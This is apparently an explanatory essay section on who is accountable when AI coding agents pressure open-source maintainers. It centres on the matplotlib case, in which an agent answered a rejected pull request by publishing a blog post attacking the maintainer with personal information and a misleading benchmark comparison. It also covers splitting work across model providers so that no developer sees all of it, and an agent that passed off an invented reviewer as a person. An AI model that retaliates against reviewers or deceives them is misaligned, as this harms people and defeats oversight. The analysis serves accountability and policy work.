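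The researchers based the idea on XZ alone, and the accounts that pressed Collin had written too little for much analysis. They found that Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file edit, compared with 47 for Collin. That could be a warning sign, but someone adding features will often make larger changes than someone maintaining old code. The proposal is a research plan, and they didn't test it as a detector on other projects.

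In *Weaponizing the Commons*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built and tested a broader system that uses repository and account data to identify eight kinds of abuse on GitHub, including fake stars, spam issues and false claims of co-authorship. Its F1 scores exceeded 89% in every category on 392 labelled examples, which contained similar numbers of abusive and legitimate cases. Abuse is presumably much rarer on GitHub as a whole, so a smaller share of the system's flags would be correct there.

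None of the eight categories is pressure on a maintainer. The closest is reputation farming, in which an account approves or comments on finished work to make its profile look active. Detecting this could help a maintainer decide how much weight to give a supporter's record, but it wouldn't show whether the supporter and the patch's author are the same person, which is the fact that changes 90% to 50%.

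## Who can be held accountable for an agent's pressure

When an agent pressures maintainers, someone has to stop it and answer for any harm it does. In the matplotlib dispute, the maintainers knew the contributor was an agent but could not find out who was running it.

### The pull request and the blog post

On 10 February 2026, the account crabby rathbun opened a pull request that replaced one way of joining arrays of numbers with a faster one. Its opening comment, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, gives time savings of 24% in one benchmark and 36% in another. Both figures came from the issue it answered. Shambaugh had written that issue and run the benchmarks himself, which took him longer than making the change would have. He had left the change as practice for a newcomer, so he closed the agent's pull request, saying the task was for human contributors.

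The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent attributed Shambaugh's decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and used personal information it had found online to argue that he was "better than this". Mossdorf quotes a passage that compares the agent's 36% improvement with Shambaugh's 25% improvement. Shambaugh himself had measured the 36% improvement. In another post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

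The agent then published an apology, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", admitting it had crossed a line and promising to read projects' guidelines more carefully. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that maintainers locked the thread after the dispute went viral. The maintainers also concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change from anyone.

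The apology was a weak remedy. The original post stayed online, and the agent kept opening pull requests elsewhere. It ran on OpenClaw, whose agents remember only what is in their files from one session to the next. A promise to behave better lasts only as long as it stays in those files, which both the agent and the operator can edit.

The attack also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally when the commenters had followed a link straight to its blog. That is one person's impression, but it suggests the post could have harmed someone less able to answer it.

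### The operator's account and Shambaugh's odds

In an anonymous statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator told it to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests, and to set reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues. It also had instructions to blog often, so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages from it.

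The operator supervised the agent very lightly. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the matplotlib post drew criticism, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences around it are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but nobody else can confirm that.

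The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It didn't mention attacking reviewers, and its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private material.

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each. The last column below adds what the operator would have to answer for.

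| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence | The operator's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post by itself | 75% | It was active day and night, and produced research and long posts faster than a person could | Careless setup and supervision |
| The operator directed or approved the post | 20% | The operator could send instructions throughout, and nobody can verify the statement | The attack itself |
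| A person posed as an agent | 5% | This kind of attack had not happened before, and people often pose as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The attack itself |

These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was well informed but also the target. His best evidence is the account's activity records, which he says show it working at regular intervals for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. This makes it very likely that a program was running the account. It is weaker evidence that the program published the post without being told to, because the operator could have sent one short instruction at any point.

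Within the 75%, it also matters who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. An operator who wrote that line could more easily have foreseen trouble, but one who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions without reading the result also risks other people's reputations.

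In all three explanations, a person started the activity and could have ended it, so the odds affect how serious the operator's fault was more than whether the operator was at fault.

### What the operator's anonymity prevented

Knowing that the contributor was an agent did help Shambaugh. He could apply matplotlib's rule at once, and he writes that he understood the post did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically.

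But Shambaugh had nobody to ask to take the post down, correct its invented details or stop the agent. He writes that in theory whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, but in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. He had to appeal publicly for the operator to contact him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists both the deployer and the underlying language model as unknown.

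Once the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and he reported that the account was no longer active on GitHub. A private message on the first day might have achieved the same thing, but it might also have failed, since this operator kept the agent running through days of bad publicity.

### Seven candidates for responsibility

Other people and organisations had some control over the agents in the matplotlib, Fedora and AISI cases. The table compares what each would typically know, what they could stop and which sanctions they could face.

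| Candidate | What it knows | What it can stop | What sanction reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions, and whatever the agent reports | The agent, at any time | Loss of accounts, or a lawsuit and public criticism if someone can identify them |
| Account owner | Who has access, and what the account posts | The agent's use of the account | Loss of the account |
| Owner of a hijacked account | Often nothing until somebody asks | The intruder's access, after recovering the account | Loss of the account, which would punish a victim |
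| Model developer | Requests to its own model | Further use of its service, but not copies on other people's computers | Lawsuits, regulators and lost customers |
| Maker of the agent software | The default settings | Little in copies that people have already installed | Lawsuits in principle, and lost users |
| Platform | The account's activity and registration details | The account and anything it posts there | Public criticism, and regulators where they have authority |
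| Organisation testing an agent | The test's design and its logs | The test | Public criticism and official oversight |

The operator is the most accountable, because only the operator both chose the agent's task and could end it. The Rathbun agent publicly disputed this, arguing that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator has more control than a boss, because they can switch the agent off, take away its access to the blog, or require their own approval before it publishes anything. The agent also said that its operator's guidance came only after the incident. If so, that could make the operator less blameworthy for the post, but not for the six days that followed.

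The account owner is usually the person who runs the agent. If they are different people, a maintainer should be able to hold the owner accountable, as GitHub's terms already do. Otherwise, a team could keep a maintainer waiting while its members argued about who had typed what.

Treating the owner of a hijacked account the same way would be unfair. An owner who took reasonable care of their credentials isn't to blame for what an intruder posted before anyone told them. Once they know, they should cut off the access, tell the affected projects and help undo the changes. But an owner could also falsely claim that their account was hijacked, and maintainers can't test that claim. GitHub can at least check for logins from unfamiliar places, though these won't settle whether the account was hijacked if the stolen token was on the owner's computer.

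A model developer can stop a harmful request if its model recognises and refuses it. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites. Rathbun's operator switched between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. If one company's model looked up a maintainer's history and another's wrote the post, the first company might see only ordinary research and the second only a request for an opinion piece. Developers are more accountable when the same model behaves badly for many operators, or when they have good evidence from testing that it will.

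The makers of agent software don't see individual conversations, but they choose the defaults. OpenClaw's default personality file included instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. Shambaugh outlines how those instructions could have led an agent to write an indignant post about him. OpenClaw's makers can't shut down every agent centrally, because people have installed the software on hundreds of thousands of computers. But they could ship new versions that hold back any post about a named person until the operator approves it. Operators could remove that setting, and doing so would be good evidence of carelessness if the agent then defamed somebody.

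GitHub hosted the pull request, the comments and the attack in the matplotlib dispute, which gave it an unusually complete view. The link Willison reproduces shows that the agent's blog, where the attack appeared, was on github.io, GitHub's web hosting service. GitHub didn't write any of this material, and it can't realistically read every comment before it appears. It is fairer to hold the platform responsible for how it answers reports, and for noticing patterns across projects that no single maintainer could see.

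An organisation that tests an agent is its operator, and has fewer excuses than a hobbyist. AISI took on some of the developers' usual responsibility when it switched off their filters. It also had logs, but logs can help stop an agent only if somebody reads them while it is running. AISI published its findings under its own name, so Demir and myNetwork's maintainer at least know whom to hold responsible.

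### Why banning the account deters little

GitHub can close an agent's account without knowing who runs it, but the operator can open another. In the previous section's invented example, an unattended agent took up 60 hours of maintainers' time across 50 projects. If GitHub then bans the account and the operator needs 15 minutes to set up a new one, maintainers lose 240 times as much time as the operator in each round. If GitHub acts twice as fast, after 25 projects, they still lose 120 times as much.

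The same agent can use the new account, because the agent's personality and memory are files that the operator can copy in seconds. Shambaugh says agents are "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated".

The threat of a ban works best on people with an established account to lose, who are also the easiest to reach without that threat. GitHub's limit on free accounts and its rule against evading blocks should make up for this, but GitHub can enforce them only if it recognises that the new account belongs to the same operator.

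A ban is still worth using because it ends the current argument, but GitHub should keep a record when it removes an account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the Rathbun account so that the public could still see what had happened.

### Whether the law reaches a code review

California's AB 316 bars an operator from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and they can present evidence that others share the fault, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) reports that the bill became law on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect.

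If Shambaugh sued the operator for defamation under California law, the operator couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. They could argue that nobody would expect a personal attack from an agent told to fix bugs, and Shambaugh could reply by pointing to "Don't stand down". The argument would then be about how careful the operator had been, which is a better question for a court than how autonomous the agent was.

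But AB 316 doesn't create a new kind of claim, so the person suing still needs an existing one, such as defamation or a failure to take ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* says is already a basis for liability. A maintainer who has spent an evening on six polite rebuttals probably has neither claim. The maintainer would also have to identify someone to sue. A court might order GitHub to hand over its information about an account, but for a free account that may be little more than an email address.

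California's bot disclosure law defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not made by a person, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17940* (2026). That fits an unattended agent well. However, the prohibition in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* covers only people who use a bot to deceive someone in California in order to encourage a sale or influence an election, so it doesn't apply to deceiving a maintainer into merging code.

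The law might apply to an agent that hid what it was while selling its services to maintainers. Kai Gritun offered paid consulting, but it told PouchDB's maintainer that it was an agent, and disclosure removes liability under this law. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), individuals such as maintainers can't sue under it, but California's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

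A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have covered code review. According to GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required anyone using a bot that others could mistake for a human to make sure the bot identified itself when first communicating with someone and answered truthfully if asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. A state Senate committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, and it doesn't appear to have moved since.

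California has since passed a narrower law, AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose customer-service chatbots that people might mistake for humans. The official summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) still describes the older bot law as a ban on misleading people for sales and similar purposes, which suggests lawmakers had not broadened it by then.

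Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the rule that comes closest to covering code review. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. DLA Piper (2026) and the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) both include AI agents among these systems. Replying to a reviewer looks like direct interaction, so a company that sells a coding agent in the EU probably has to build in some form of disclosure, wherever it is based.

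This duty is harder to assign when a hobbyist combines free agent software with several companies' models. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. That could be the maker of the software, and perhaps the hobbyist. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't apply to systems covered by Article 50, so OpenClaw's licence wouldn't remove the duty.

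The Act has separate duties for deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. When they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The operator says nobody reviewed the post about Shambaugh. But a quarrel over one pull request may not be a matter of public interest, and the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. The definition also excludes platforms that only host what others create.

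The matplotlib post appeared nearly six months before Article 50 began to apply. An AI disclosure notice would have added little anyway, because the agent's website already identified it as AI. None of these disclosure rules would have given matplotlib's maintainers the operator's name or contact details.

### Agent identifiers and verifiable delegation

Shambaugh has called for policy that would identify AI agents, trace who owns them, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce the rules. Two technical ideas could support this. An agent identifier is a lasting label that links an agent's activity, or all of one operator's agents, across accounts. Verifiable delegation is a record that lets others check that a particular person authorised an agent to do particular things.

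When Shambaugh was looking for the agent's operator, he asked anyone claiming to run it to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. A stranger could send a key but couldn't post it there. The operator doesn't have to give a name, but the check proves only that the claimant controls the account, so an intruder could also pass it. It also works only if the operator wants to come forward.

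With a delegation record, an operator could use a digital signature to authorise one agent to open pull requests and comment on three named projects until 31 December. The agent would include this authorisation with each request, and GitHub would check the signature, the project and the date before posting anything. GitHub would reject a comment on a fourth project. If the operator withdrew the authorisation, GitHub would reject anything the agent tried to post after that.

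This would give investigators a clear record of who had authorised what. If GitHub required proof of presence before anyone could sign a new authorisation, a thief with only a stolen token couldn't create one. But the record wouldn't show whether the agent was behaving well, so an agent that posted six polite rebuttals on an authorised project would pass the check every time.

### A pseudonym for each operator

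Maintainers could reach an operator, and recognise the same one again, without learning a real name. One design would work like this:

1. The operator registers with GitHub and confirms something that is hard to replace, such as a payment method or an identity document.
2. GitHub assigns a pseudonym, for example "operator heron-42", and shows it beside everything the operator's agents post.
3. Maintainers can write to the pseudonym, and GitHub delivers the message to the operator, not to the agent.
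4. A block on the pseudonym covers all of the operator's agents, including any they register later.
5. GitHub reveals the identity behind it only under published conditions, such as a court order.

With this in place, Shambaugh could have written to Rathbun's operator on the day the post appeared. If the operator had ignored him, GitHub could have suspended all of that operator's agents at once. A banned operator could no longer return in 15 minutes under the same registration, and would need another payment method or identity. Maintainers would also know that two endorsements from agents with the same pseudonym came from one source.

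The design's main weakness is that an operator can avoid registration by running the agent through an ordinary account. The invented reviewer in AISI's test would not have carried a pseudonym, because the agent was passing her off as a person. GitHub could encourage registration by letting registered agents post more, and could suspend unregistered agents when it finds them. Even so, the design would work better for tracing careless operators than determined ones.

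Identity checks would also exclude people who have no payment card or suitable document, and a list of who runs which agents would attract thieves and governments. A payment card reveals less than a passport but is easier to borrow or steal. A long-standing personal account would probably be enough for an agent that comments on a few projects, with stronger checks only for operators who want to approach hundreds of them.

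A single pseudonym used everywhere would also let strangers collect everything an operator's agents had done, and perhaps work out who the operator was. GitHub could instead show each project a different pseudonym for the same operator. Maintainers on separate projects then couldn't tell from the pseudonyms that they were dealing with the same operator, but GitHub could still add up their complaints. That seems the better default, because a maintainer mainly has to deal with their own threads, and GitHub is better placed to notice the other 49.

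Large companies would need several pseudonyms. If a company's 300 engineers shared one, a single badly configured agent could get all their agents blocked.

### Whether to name operators in public

Leaving operators unnamed is unfair. The agent's post put Shambaugh's full name in its title, while the person who ran the agent risked nothing under their own name. Naming operators would expose them to the same kind of public judgement, and they would probably supervise their agents more closely.

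Ars Technica's coverage of the dispute in the same month supports this. The news site published an article containing quotations that AI had fabricated and attributed to Shambaugh. It then withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be unhappy with. But the site was under pressure mostly because it had a reputation to protect. A pseudonym with years of good work behind it can also have a reputation to protect, and may have more of one than a legal name that nobody recognises.

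Naming an operator publicly can also do harm out of proportion to the offence. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself, because he didn't think "a witch hunt is productive". A general rule of exposing operators could reveal where a volunteer lives, or let an employer find out about work they do in their spare time.

The promise of anonymity may have helped in this case. Shambaugh had told the operator they could contact him anonymously, and they did, sharing the instructions and the personality file. If they had been required to give a name, they might have just deleted the agent. But anonymity also let them offer what Shambaugh calls a "half-hearted apology" and leave without explaining the six days.

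A name on a profile also doesn't prove much unless somebody has checked it. The fake reviewer in the AISI test had a full name, a job and a country. If maintainers came to trust accounts with real-looking names, concealed agents would benefit and honest contributors who use pseudonyms would look suspicious.

For most disputes over code, a stable pseudonym and a working way to contact the operator seem sufficient. A false and damaging accusation against a named person is different because the victim may need someone to sue. The conditions for revealing an identity should be strict enough to stop an irritated company from unmasking somebody who reported a flaw in its software. A maintainer's complaint about repetitive replies shouldn't meet those conditions, but a published post with invented facts about a volunteer might, once a judge had looked at the evidence.
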